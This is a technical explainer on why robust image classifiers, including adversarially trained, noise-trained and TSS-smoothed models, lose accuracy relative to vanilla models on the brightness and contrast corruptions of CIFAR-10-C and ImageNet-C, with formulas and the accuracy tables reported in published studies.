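# Why brightness and contrast changes defeat robust image classifiers

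## Robust classifiers, corruption benchmarks and the two transforms

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A robust classifier is trained to give the same answer when the picture is perturbed. On strongly brightened or low-contrast pictures, some robust classifiers make more mistakes than ordinary ones.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) measured 55.3% accuracy for a robust model at the strongest contrast reduction of a standard benchmark, against 85.7% for its undefended counterpart. A 2021 study of TSS, a defence with mathematical guarantees, reported that even a model trained on brightness and contrast changes had trouble with severe brightness. Both kinds of change can occur without an attacker, since daylight and scene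 lighting vary, and anyone who chose a robust model for its stability would expect it to handle them at least as well as an ordinary one. Understanding why it may not requires knowing what the training guarded against and exactly how the test changed each pixel.

### Ordinary and robust training

A vanilla model is a classifier trained in the ordinary way, without a defence. A training program adjusts the network's parameters θ until the average of a loss function L(θ, x, y) over the training images is small. The loss is large when the network gives little weight to the true label y of image x. Ordinary training usually includes some mild alteration of the images, such as random cropping and mirroring. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the trained model classifies correctly. For the vanilla model of Ford and colleagues, it is about 95% on CIFAR-10, a collection of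 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Clean accuracy is lower on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

Vanilla models have a well-known weakness: an adversary can often compute a change to the image, too small for a person to notice, that makes the network answer wrongly. Adversarial training puts such an adversary inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

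min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation finds the change δ that most raises the loss on image x while staying within the limit ε, called the perturbation radius. The outer minimisation adjusts the network to make this worst-case loss small, averaged over images (the E in the formula). Under the ℓ∞ norm used here, ε caps the change to each colour value of each pixel separately. At ε = 8/255, for instance, no value may move by more than 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Other studies use the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which permits a large change to a few pixels or a tiny one to many.

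Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. This method starts from a random point within the limit, moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings the result back within the limit if necessary, and repeats. They restarted this search 100,000 times on single images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses, so they expect other gradient-based attacks to do little better. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. If the worst-case loss is small, no permitted change fools the network, but the objective does not constrain its predictions on images beyond the limit.

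Gaussian augmentation trains a classifier on images with random noise instead of adversarial perturbations. In the version that Ford and colleagues used, the training program picks a noise level σ at random between zero and an upper bound (0.4 for one of their ImageNet models, where pixel values run from 0 to 1). It then adds a normally distributed random number with standard deviation σ to each pixel value and keeps the label. It draws the noise independently for every image in every batch.

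Noise of this kind is a long way from a calculated attack, and it may seem strange to count the resulting models as robust in the same sense. The link is geometrical. For a linear classifier, which separates two classes by a flat boundary, the error rate μ under noise of level σ fixes the distance d from the clean image to the nearest misclassified point:

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is about 0.23. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 numbers, lies at a distance of about 5.54. An error rate that looks harmless therefore puts a mistake more than twenty times closer to the image than the noise itself usually reaches. Neural networks are not linear, but the ones that Ford and colleagues measured came close to this relation, and training on noise did make them moderately harder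 to attack.

Randomised smoothing works at the moment of classification instead. Take any trained base classifier f. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, define a new classifier g from it:

g(x) = the class k for which P( f(x + η) = k ) is largest, with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

In practice a program makes many noisy copies of the image, runs f on each and returns the most frequent answer. The base classifier has to cope with noise for this to be any use, so smoothing normally goes together with Gaussian augmentation. What the extra computation buys is a proof. Suppose f gives the leading class with probability at least p₁ and every other class with probability at most p₂. Then no change to x with an ℓ2 norm below

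r = (σ/2) [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

can alter the answer of g. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01 the radius comes to about 1.16. Sampling can only estimate the two probabilities, so the guarantee carries a small chance of error, which the user sets in advance.

The noise needed for the proof lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 67% for a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25, and 49% of its answers were both correct and certified out to a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1 they could certify 12% out to a radius of 3, but clean accuracy fell to 44%. Even these radii are small, since an ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a change of about 8 steps in each of 1,000 pixels. Smoothing can also use random brightness and contrast changes instead of pixel noise, as TSS does.

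### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the test sets that most researchers use to measure how a network trained against one kind of perturbation performs under others. The paper distinguishes two quantities that are often both called "robustness". Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change, which the attacker tailors to the classifier. Corruption robustness is average accuracy under a fixed set of alterations, the same for every classifier. The definitions don't link the two outside the small region that the adversary may search.

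ImageNet-C applies fifteen types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic deformation, pixelation and JPEG compression

Hendrycks and Dietterich group brightness with the weather effects in their results and describe it as varying with daylight. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) groups it with the digital effects. The choice of group doesn't affect any of the numbers, but it is a reminder that the mechanisms of brightness and contrast are less alike than their pairing on television controls suggests.

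Each type comes at five severities, making 75 corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich describe as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test set. The files that Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) released as *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* contain all 10,000 test images at each severity, so each corruption type has 50,000 images. Wang and colleagues count nineteen types in CIFAR-10-C because they include four extras (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and a change of colour saturation) that are reserved for tuning in ImageNet-C.

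Both sets are meant to test a network on alterations it did not see in training. The first version of the benchmark paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The published version only discourages the practice and asks researchers to declare it. Training on the test corruptions would make a network look more robust to new alterations than it is. Gaussian augmentation is in tension with this rule because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruption types, and Ford and colleagues leave that type out of their overall scores. A similar problem arises when a model trained on brightness and contrast changes is tested on either one, since only the strength or exact form of the change can be new to it.

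Ordinary networks make far more errors on low-contrast images than on brightened ones. AlexNet, the 2012 network that Hendrycks and Dietterich use as a baseline, misclassifies 43.5% of clean ImageNet images. Averaged over the five severities, it misclassifies 56.5% of brightened images, the lowest error rate among the fifteen corruption types, and 85.3% of low-contrast images, a rate exceeded only by snow and the three noises. ResNet-50, a stronger network, misclassifies 23.9% of clean images, and its published scores imply error rates of roughly 32% for brightness and 61% for contrast. A robust model therefore has much more room to improve on a vanilla model for contrast than for brightness, and one that does worse than the vanilla model on brightness does so on a comparatively easy corruption.

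ImageNet-C is released as lightly compressed JPEG files, but researchers can also run the code and corrupt the images in memory, and the two versions can give very different accuracies. On the most severe Gaussian noise, Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy for a noise-trained ImageNet model on images corrupted in memory and 10% on the released files. A robust model's shortfall is therefore meaningful only if both models were tested on the same version. Hendrycks and Dietterich also found in 2018 that robustness on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones, so results do not carry over from one dataset to the other.

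Both benchmarks also assume that a corrupted image keeps its label. Ford and colleagues state this as a common assumption. It is safe for light fog but less obviously safe for an image with a twentieth of its contrast left.

ImageNet-C's corruptions are still new to a network trained only on ImageNet, but large collections of pictures from the web contain plenty of blurred, noisy and foggy photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found close relatives of these corruptions in LAION-400M, one such collection. They tested 58 vision models on a sixteen-class version of ImageNet-C and found average accuracies near or above 60%, with the stronger models bunched together at the top. High accuracy there may mean that a model generalises, or only that its training data included similar corruptions. Their replacement benchmark uses six deliberately artificial distortions,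 one of which changes the luminance of an image in a checkerboard pattern. The puzzle about robust classifiers is clearest for models trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet alone, where a vanilla model's advantage cannot come from billions of extra photographs.

### What the two transforms do to a pixel

YAMLE, a machine-learning library, contains an adaptation of the benchmark's released code, with separate constants for small and large images. The brightness and contrast functions both start by dividing the pixel values by 255, which scales them to between 0 and 1.

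The contrast function computes

x′ = m + c(x − m)

where x is a pixel's value in one colour channel, m is the mean of that channel over the whole image, and c is the contrast factor. Each pixel keeps a fraction c of its distance from the mean. At c = 1 nothing changes, and at c = 0 the picture would be a single flat colour.

The brightness function first converts the image from red, green and blue to HSV, a description of colour by hue, saturation and value. The value V of a pixel is simply the largest of its three colour channels. The function adds a constant b to it and cuts the sum off at 1,

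V′ = min(V + b, 1)

and then converts the image back. That cut is the clipping. The constants are these:

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast factor c, ImageNet-C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Contrast factor c, CIFAR-10-C | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Brightness added b, ImageNet-C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Brightness added b, CIFAR-10-C | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

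The same severity number means a much milder change on CIFAR-10-C than on ImageNet-C. The strongest brightness change on CIFAR-10-C equals severity 3 on ImageNet-C. For contrast, severity 3 on CIFAR-10-C equals severity 1 on ImageNet-C, and severity 5 falls between ImageNet-C's severities 3 and 4. Severity 5 leaves 15% of the original contrast on CIFAR-10-C but only 5% on ImageNet-C, so accuracy at severity 5 is hard to interpret without knowing the dataset.

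Take an image whose channel mean is 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, and look at three grey pixels in it with values 40, 120 and 200. At severity 5 they become:

| | Dark pixel | Middle pixel | Light pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | 120 | 200 |
| Contrast, ImageNet-C | 116 | 120 | 124 |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10-C | 108 | 120 | 132 |
| Brightness, ImageNet-C | about 168 | about 248 | 255 |
| Brightness, CIFAR-10-C | about 117 | about 197 | 255 |

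Contrast reduction shrinks both gaps, from 80 steps to 4 on ImageNet-C. It shrinks every difference in the image by the same factor and leaves the average colour unchanged. It causes no clipping, because each new value lies between x and m and so stays within the permitted range.

The brightness change instead adds 127.5 to each pixel, so the gap between the dark and middle pixels stays at 80 steps. The light pixel would reach 327.5, but the scale stops at 255, so its gap from the middle pixel shrinks from 80 steps to about 7. If the middle pixel had started at 130, the two would have become identical. At severity 5 on ImageNet-C, every grey above the midpoint of the scale turns white, and any detail in those greys can't be recovered. On CIFAR-10-C, the loss begins at 70% of full brightness, or about 179. Lighter photographs therefore lose more detail, and a dark one may lose none.

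For coloured pixels, the conversion back from HSV multiplies all three channels by the same ratio, V′/V, because it holds hue and saturation fixed. Adding 0.5 to the value of a dull orange pixel with channels 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225, which more than doubles the differences between the channels. Clipping in HSV removes only differences in value, so a red pixel and a green one that both reach the limit are still red and green. The common description of brightness as "adding a constant to every pixel" is therefore exact for greys but wrong for saturated colours. The difference matters when a defence is trained on the simple addition and then tested on the benchmark's version.

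Contrast reduction destroys detail when the result is stored. In exact arithmetic the transform is reversible, because the mean m stays the same and anyone who knows c can recover the original as m + (x′ − m)/c. But image files store only whole numbers from 0 to 255. imgaug, an image-augmentation library that wraps code derived from the benchmark's, always outputs 8-bit whole numbers, according to its documentation. At c = 0.05 the full range of 255 steps shrinks to 12.75, so up to 256 distinct values per channel become 13 or 14, and about twenty neighbouring levels merge into one. In the example image, pixels of 120 and 129 would become 120 and 120.45, and both would be stored as 120. At CIFAR-10-C's c = 0.15, 39 or 40 levels remain, and fewer than seven old levels merge into each new one. A severe contrast image therefore loses faint texture and soft shading but keeps a strong edge as a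 step of a few levels.

Both changes are also far larger than the perturbations used in standard adversarial training. Adding 0.5 moves a grey pixel by up to 127.5 steps, compared with a limit of 8 at ε = 8/255, and contrast reduction moved the dark pixel in the example by 76 steps. In the ℓ2 norm, adding 0.3 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image, with no clipping, is a change of length 0.3 × √3072, or about 16.6. The certified radii of Cohen and colleagues stop at about 3, even on the much larger ImageNet pictures. A robust model therefore has no guarantee of classifying a brightened image correctly, but a vanilla model has none either, so the lack of a guarantee cannot explain why the robust model does worse.

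### The shortfall and its two parts

The shortfall is the vanilla model's accuracy minus the robust model's on the same corrupted images, in percentage points. It is positive when the robust model is worse. Robust training often lowers clean accuracy, as the smoothed ImageNet classifiers illustrate, and a model that starts lower may end lower without being any more sensitive to the corruption. Write V and R for the clean accuracies of the vanilla and the robust model, and V′ and R′ for their accuracies on the corrupted images. Then

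V′ − R′ = (V − R) + [ (R − R′) − (V − V′) ]

The first term is the robust model's loss in clean accuracy relative to the vanilla model. The bracket compares the two models' drops in accuracy from clean to corrupted images, and only this part measures the effect of brightness or contrast. It can be negative even when the shortfall is positive. In that case, the robust model lost less accuracy under corruption than the vanilla model, but was still less accurate on corrupted images because its clean accuracy was lower.

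Hendrycks and Dietterich had a similar concern when they defined relative corruption error, which subtracts a network's clean error from its error on corrupted images and divides the result by the same difference for AlexNet. By that measure, they found that networks from AlexNet to ResNet had barely gained in robustness, although their plain error on corrupted images had fallen steadily. But a ten-class classifier that can no longer detect the object still guesses right about one time in ten, so a model with 80% clean accuracy can hardly drop by more than 70 points, while one with 95% can drop by 85. Where both models are near chance, the bracketed drop will therefore make the robust one look better than it is.

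## A model trained on brightness and contrast that fails on severe brightness

In *TSS*, Li, Weber and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on brightened and low-contrast images and proved guarantees for it. Despite this training, it did much worse than a vanilla model on the most severe brightness corruption of both benchmarks, though it did better on severe contrast corruption. TSS stands for transformation-specific smoothing, a version of randomised smoothing that varies the brightness or contrast of the whole image instead of adding noise to each pixel.

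### Smoothing over two numbers instead of 150,528

The certified radii of Cohen and colleagues are far too small to cover a visible change of brightness, which alters all 150,528 numbers of a 224 × 224 pixel ImageNet picture. But a single number is enough to describe the change, and TSS randomises that number. Write φ(x, α) for the image x after a transform with parameter α. The smoothed classifier is

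g(x) = the class y for which E[ p(y | φ(x, ε)) ] is largest

where p is the base classifier's probability for class y and ε is a random parameter. As with pixel noise, a program estimates the result from many randomly altered copies of the image.

For brightness and contrast together, the transform has two parameters:

φ(x, (k, b)) = e^k (x + b)

The transformation adds b to every pixel value and then multiplies the result by e^k. The exponential keeps the contrast factor positive. Setting k = 0 leaves the contrast unchanged, and k = −0.69 halves it.

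The proof depends on what happens when two such changes follow each other:

e^k₂ ( e^k₁ (x + b₁) + b₂ ) = e^(k₁+k₂) ( x + b₁ + e^(−k₁) b₂ )

The right-hand side is again one brightness shift followed by one multiplication. Li and colleagues call a transform with this property resolvable. The two contrast parameters add up. The brightness shifts add up too, except that the second is multiplied by e^(−k₁) because the first change has already rescaled the image. Clipping between the two steps would break the identity. TSS leaves clipping out and shrinks pixel values towards zero instead of towards the image mean, so its brightness and contrast changes both differ slightly from the benchmark's.

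Suppose that an attacker applies (k, b) to an image and TSS then applies its own random change, with standard deviation σ for the contrast parameter and τ for the brightness. By the identity, the result is the original image after a single random change, centred on (k, b) instead of zero, whose brightness part has standard deviation e^(−k)τ instead of τ. The attack has only shifted and rescaled the distribution from which TSS draws its copies. Probability theory limits how far this can swing the vote, and the limit holds for any base classifier.

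### What the certificate guarantees

The program first estimates p_A, a lower bound on the base classifier's average probability for the leading class, from 100,000 random copies. It then corrects this figure for the stretched brightness distribution. For k above zero, the corrected bound is

p̃_A = 2 [ 1 − Φ( e^k Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A/2) ) ]

and a similar formula covers k at or below zero. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Every other class can have at most p̃_B = 1 − p̃_A. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for x and for e^k (x + b) whenever

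√( (k/σ)² + (b / (e^(−k)τ))² ) < ½ [ Φ⁻¹(p̃_A) − Φ⁻¹(p̃_B) ]

The left side is the size of the attack, measured in standard deviations of the random changes, and the right side is the margin by which the leading class wins. If the attack is smaller than the margin, the answer can't change. The condition has the same form as the radius of Cohen and colleagues, but it measures distance in a plane of brightness and contrast settings rather than in the space of all possible images.

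If the attacker changes only brightness, k is zero and the condition simplifies. With τ = 0.4 and an added brightness of 0.4, the left side equals 1, and the leading class needs about 84% of the vote. If the attacker also raises the contrast by 40%, with σ = 0.4 as well, the left side grows to about 1.63 and the required share rises to about 96%. An attacker may choose any pair (k, b) within a range, and nobody can check them all because there are infinitely many. Li and colleagues therefore tighten the condition slightly, so that checking two corners of the range is enough to certify all of it.

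Li and colleagues set the certificate's chance of error at 0.1%. The certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer stays the same, and an unchanged answer can still be wrong. Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly and the condition holds over the whole range.

Li and colleagues train the base classifier on randomly altered copies of images and add a penalty when its predictions for different copies of the same image disagree. On CIFAR-10, they train a 110-layer network from scratch for 150 epochs (passes through the training data). On ImageNet, they start from an ordinary pretrained ResNet-50 and train it for only two more epochs. They train a separate model for each transform and additional models for combinations of transforms.

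### The test that TSS passes

In Li and colleagues' own brightness test, the attacker may choose any b between −0.4 and 0.4. On ImageNet, the brightness model had a clean accuracy of 72.2% and a certified accuracy of 70.0%. Its empirical accuracy, the share of images it classified correctly under every attack they tried, was 70.4%. The vanilla model had a higher clean accuracy, 74.4%, but fell to 18.4% under attack. On CIFAR-10, the TSS model kept 87.2% accuracy under attack and the vanilla model kept 42.6%.

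These are worst-case figures. The simplest attack draws 100 values of b at random from the permitted range, and an image counts as correct only if the model classifies all 100 versions correctly. A second attack favours values near the ends of the range, where mistakes are more likely. A third starts from random values and adjusts each in ten small steps, choosing the step that most raises the loss each time. Li and colleagues report the lower accuracy from their stronger attacks.

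Such a test is very hard for a model that is usually but not always right. An image that a model classifies correctly at 95% of all brightness settings has about a 60% chance of being classified correctly in all of ten independent random tries, and a 0.6% chance in all of 100. The vanilla ImageNet model's score also fell, from 31.6% with ten random tries to 19.6% with 100, while the TSS model's only went from 70.8% to 70.4%. The 18.4% is therefore not the vanilla model's accuracy on a typical brightened picture. The attacker may also darken the image, and because nothing clips the result, some of the pixel values that reach the network lie outside the range of any real photograph.

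Brightness changes somewhat beyond the certified range reduced the TSS model's accuracy only slightly. When the permitted range grew to ±0.5 on ImageNet, the TSS model still had 70.0% empirical and 69.6% certified accuracy, while the vanilla model fell to 5.2%. On CIFAR-10, the TSS model had 87.0% accuracy even at ±0.55.

Li and colleagues judged a contrast attack by itself too weak to test, so they combined it with brightness, allowing each to change by up to 40% in either direction. On ImageNet, the model trained for this combination had 61.4% certified accuracy and 68.4% empirical accuracy, while the vanilla model had 0% accuracy under attack. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-10 were 82.4%, 85.8% and 9.6%. The lowest contrast factor in this range, 0.6, is still milder than the mildest contrast reduction in ImageNet-C.

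### The test at severity 5

Li and colleagues then tested whether TSS also helps against corruptions that its certificate does not cover. They used a different model, trained on Gaussian blur, translation, brightness and contrast together. On CIFAR-10, the brightness and contrast parameters had a standard deviation of 0.3, the blur had an average squared radius of 1, and the shifts in position had a standard deviation of 10 pixels in each direction. On ImageNet, these values were 0.4, 5 and 20 pixels. They also added faint pixel noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to help with unforeseen corruptions.

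This combined model is certified for brightness and contrast changes of up to 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on ImageNet, along with limited blur and translation. At severity 5, the benchmarks increase brightness by 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for ImageNet. These changes are outside the certified range, so poor accuracy on them doesn't contradict the certificate.

For each corruption, they measured accuracy on 500 test images at severity 5. Each image now has one fixed alteration, the same for every model, with no search for a worse one. They compared TSS with the vanilla model and with AugMix, a training method that blends several randomly altered copies of each picture. The table gives the accuracies in percent for brightness, contrast and some of the other seventeen corruptions.

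| Corruption | CIFAR-10: vanilla | AugMix | TSS | ImageNet: vanilla | AugMix | TSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 82.4 | 82.4 | 71.8 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 35.8 |
| Contrast | 23.8 | 26.0 | 49.8 | 4.2 | 11.6 | 5.0 |
| Colour saturation | 79.6 | 83.4 | 63.6 | 41.6 | 43.4 | 25.8 |
| Fog | 63.4 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 24.0 | 22.2 | 18.0 |
| Spatter | 72.8 | 82.0 | 69.0 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 17.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 34.8 | 56.4 | 62.8 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 12.8 |
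| Gaussian blur | 34.6 | 67.4 | 75.8 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 33.0 |
| Defocus blur | 49.0 | 72.2 | 75.6 | 14.0 | 22.6 | 25.6 |
| Average of all 19 | 53.9 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 18.3 | 25.7 | 21.9 |

On average, the TSS model is better than the vanilla model, and on CIFAR-10 it also beats AugMix. It more than doubles the vanilla model's accuracy on Gaussian blur, and the gain extends to defocus blur, which it was not trained on. But although it was trained on brightness changes, it is less accurate on them than the vanilla model, by 10.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 21.0 points on ImageNet.

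The TSS model falls below the baseline on brightness but not on contrast. On contrast, it leads by 26.0 points on CIFAR-10, close to its 28-point lead on Gaussian noise, and by 0.8 points on ImageNet, with both models nearly always wrong. Its other large shortfall on both datasets is on colour saturation, where it trails by about 16 points. It trails by less on fog and spatter.

AugMix almost exactly matches the vanilla model on brightness and does much better on noise and blur. A model can therefore become more robust to other corruptions without losing accuracy on bright images.

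With a sample of 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the two models' results were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 5 to 16 points for the brightness shortfall on CIFAR-10, from about 15 to 27 for the brightness shortfall on ImageNet, and from about 20 to 32 for the contrast lead on CIFAR-10. These three differences are too large to be due to sampling chance, but the 0.8-point difference on ImageNet contrast amounts to four images out of 500 and could easily be.

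The amount of added brightness cannot by itself explain the poor ImageNet-C result. In the earlier test, the brightness model had a certified accuracy of 69.6% over a range that includes b = 0.5, the amount ImageNet-C adds at severity 5. The combined model scored 35.8% on ImageNet-C. The two tests used different models and different forms of the transform. Li and colleagues did not run the brightness model on ImageNet-C, which would have separated the effects of these two differences.

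### How much of the shortfall is due to brightness

The combined model is less accurate than the vanilla model even on clean images. It classifies 77.6% of them correctly on CIFAR-10, against 88.6% for the vanilla model, and 61.6% on ImageNet, against 74.4%. The shortfall can therefore be split into the robust model's loss in clean accuracy and the difference between the two models' drops under corruption:

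| | Shortfall | Lost clean accuracy | Difference in drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, CIFAR-10 | 10.6 | 11.0 | −0.4 |
| Brightness, ImageNet | 21.0 | 12.8 | 8.2 |
| Contrast, CIFAR-10 | −26.0 | 11.0 | −37.0 |
| Contrast, ImageNet | −0.8 | 12.8 | −13.6 |

On CIFAR-10, severe brightness lowers the TSS model's accuracy by 5.8 points and the vanilla model's by 6.2, so the TSS model is no more sensitive to brightness. It is less accurate than the vanilla model on bright images, but by about as much as on ordinary ones, so it is misleading to say that it "fails on severe brightness".

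The description fits better on ImageNet. Brightness lowers the TSS model's accuracy by 25.8 points and the vanilla model's by 17.6, so 8.2 points of the shortfall remain after accounting for the TSS model's lower clean accuracy. The TSS model keeps 58% of its clean accuracy and the vanilla model 76%, whereas on CIFAR-10 both keep about 93%. The 8.2-point estimate is less certain than the shortfall itself because it combines four measured accuracies. If the samples were independent, its standard error would be about 4.2 points, which would put 8.2 near the limit of what chance could plausibly produce. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, since models tend to misclassify the same difficult images.

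Blur appears to be responsible for most of the lost clean accuracy. Li and colleagues also report the clean accuracy of the models that they trained on fewer transforms:

| Transforms in training | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (vanilla) | 88.6 | 74.4 |
| Brightness | 87.8 | 72.2 |
| Brightness and contrast | 86.8 | 72.2 |
| Translation | 87.0 | 73.0 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.2 | 59.2 |
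| All four | 77.6 | 61.6 |

Training on brightness and contrast lowers clean accuracy by about two points, while training on blur lowers it by 12 to 15. The blur models in this table used stronger blur than the combined model, but an ImageNet model trained with exactly the combined model's blur setting has a clean accuracy of 63.4%. Much of the combined model's shortfall on brightness therefore comes from its defence against blur. A TSS model for brightness and contrast alone might have come much closer to the vanilla model on the benchmark, or even passed it.

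The TSS model started from a pretrained network and was trained for only two more epochs. If that network handled bright images about as well as the vanilla model did, then either the further training or the smoothing itself must have weakened that ability and caused the remaining ImageNet shortfall.

It is hard to tell which of them caused the extra drop, because Li and colleagues do not state whether the benchmark figures come from the smoothed or the base classifier. Their description suggests the smoothed one, since they write that the models are the same as in their main experiments, where they attack smoothed TSS models. They mention smoothing the vanilla and AugMix models only when they compute certified accuracy. If so, the TSS classifier applied further random blur, translation, brightness and contrast changes to images that the benchmark had already brightened, while the vanilla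 model classified those images unchanged. Some of the extra drop could then come from voting over even brighter copies. If the figures come from the base classifier instead, the clean accuracies above may not be the right ones to subtract, and the split would change.

### The authors' conjecture and later tests

Li and colleagues used four kinds of image change in training and compared how well the benefit of each carried over to the benchmark. They rate noise the best because it also helped against impulse and shot noise, and they find that Gaussian blur helped against several other blurs. They write that brightness and contrast have "the poorest generalization ability", although these seem to be among the simplest transformations. They looked through the corrupted images and judged them hard even for people to distinguish. They conjecture that overly severe corruption could explain the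 poor performance, but they ran no experiment to test this and leave a closer study to future work.

The conjecture treats brightness and contrast as one case, but the paper's own numbers don't support this. On CIFAR-10, the TSS model's gain over the vanilla model is nearly as large for contrast as for Gaussian noise, the kind of change the paper rates best. Severe contrast is still hard in absolute terms, and on ImageNet the TSS model's accuracy is lower for contrast than for any of the other eighteen corruptions. But on both datasets the vanilla model is most accurate on bright images, so an ordinary network can still use them, regardless of how well people can see what is in them.

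Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), including TSS co-author Bhavya Kailkhura, reject such an explanation for a related kind of model in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They used CIFAR-10-C to test classifiers smoothed with pixel noise, and measured the average certified radius, counting it as zero for every wrong answer. The radius shrank most on a group of five corruptions (brightness, contrast, fog, frost and snow), by up to 54% between clean images and severity 5. Sun and colleagues argue that these corruptions are not simply too difficult, because other robust but uncertified models stay accurate on them at every severity. This is only indirect evidence against the conjecture for TSS, because the result pools five corruptions and the models were not trained on brightness or contrast changes.

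Later work on certificates has repeated part of the benchmark test. *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) extends smoothing to transforms that have no convenient formula, such as zoom blur, by training a second network to imitate them. On CIFAR-10-C brightness, the paper reports 72.1% for its own method, 71.8% for TSS and 82.4% for AugMix. The last two figures match those of Li and colleagues to the decimal and probably come from that earlier paper, which would make the 72.1% the only new measurement. It cannot come from a sample of 500 images, because 72.1% of 500 is 360.5. The comparison omits the vanilla model and contrast. If the earlier vanilla figure of 82.4% applies here too, GSmooth scores 10.3 points below the vanilla model, nearly the same gap as for TSS. Like TSS, GSmooth does well on a worst-case test of brightness, with 85.9% on CIFAR-10 against 9.6% for a vanilla model.

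Certificates for brightness have improved little. In *General Lipschitz*, Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2023) derived a different guarantee for resolvable transforms and certified 69% of ImageNet images for brightness changes within ±0.4. They reported 68% for TSS. Li and colleagues had reported 70.0% for TSS, which was already within about two points of their brightness model's clean accuracy. An image must be correctly classified to count as certified, so a better proof could raise that figure by at most about two points.

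## Adversarial training and noise training: how far accuracy falls

Adversarial training and Gaussian augmentation do not expose models to brightness or contrast changes. The TSS model did worse than a vanilla model on severe brightness changes but, on CIFAR-10, much better on severe contrast changes. Adversarially trained and noise-trained models mostly show the opposite pattern. They classify brightened photographs about as well as their clean accuracy would suggest, but can fall tens of percentage points behind a vanilla model on low-contrast ones.

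### Contrast and fog on CIFAR-10-C

Ford and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues alongside a vanilla model and two models trained with noise, one at levels up to 0.1 and the other up to 0.4. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, as contrast falls.

| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 94.7 | 94.2 | 93.7 | 92.5 | 85.7 |
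| Adversarially trained | 86.7 | 84.6 | 82.1 | 76.4 | 55.3 |
| Noise up to 0.1 | 90.5 | 77.1 | 63.7 | 43.7 | 19.4 |
| Noise up to 0.4 | 76.5 | 50.7 | 36.5 | 26.0 | 18.0 |

At severity 1, the adversarially trained model is 8 points less accurate than the vanilla model. Most of that gap probably comes from the adversarially trained model's lower clean accuracy, because the mildest setting keeps three quarters of the contrast and barely lowers the vanilla model's accuracy. By severity 5, the gap grows to 30 points.

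The noise-trained models lose far more accuracy. The one trained with milder noise starts out more accurate than the adversarially trained model, but at severity 5 its shortfall is 66 points and it classifies only 19.4% of the images correctly, not far above chance.

Fog also lowers the contrast by laying a pale haze over the picture. At severity 5, the vanilla model classifies 76.6% of foggy images correctly, the adversarially trained model 44.2%, and the two noise-trained models 38.0% and 24.0%.

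Brightening images lowers accuracy much less. Averaged over the five severities, accuracy is 94.0% for the vanilla model, 87.1% for the adversarially trained one and 91.8% for the model with milder noise. The adversarially trained model is about as accurate on the mildest fog and the mildest contrast reduction, so brightening seems to barely reduce its accuracy.

The overall average does not show these drops in accuracy. The model trained with milder noise has the highest average of the four across the benchmark, 81.2% against 76.3% for the vanilla model, because it gains so much on other corruptions. On shot noise, for example, accuracy rises from 59.3% to 91.8%. Someone choosing by average accuracy would pick this model, even though it is close to guessing on the faintest images.

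The size of the contrast shortfall also depends heavily on the vanilla model. Ford and colleagues' vanilla model still reaches 85.7% at severity 5, while Li and colleagues' scored 23.8% on the same corruption, well below Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained model. Sampling error with 500 images is too small to explain that difference. The networks and their training differ, and preprocessing could matter even more, since stretching every image to a standard contrast before classification undoes most of the corruption. Comparisons within each paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

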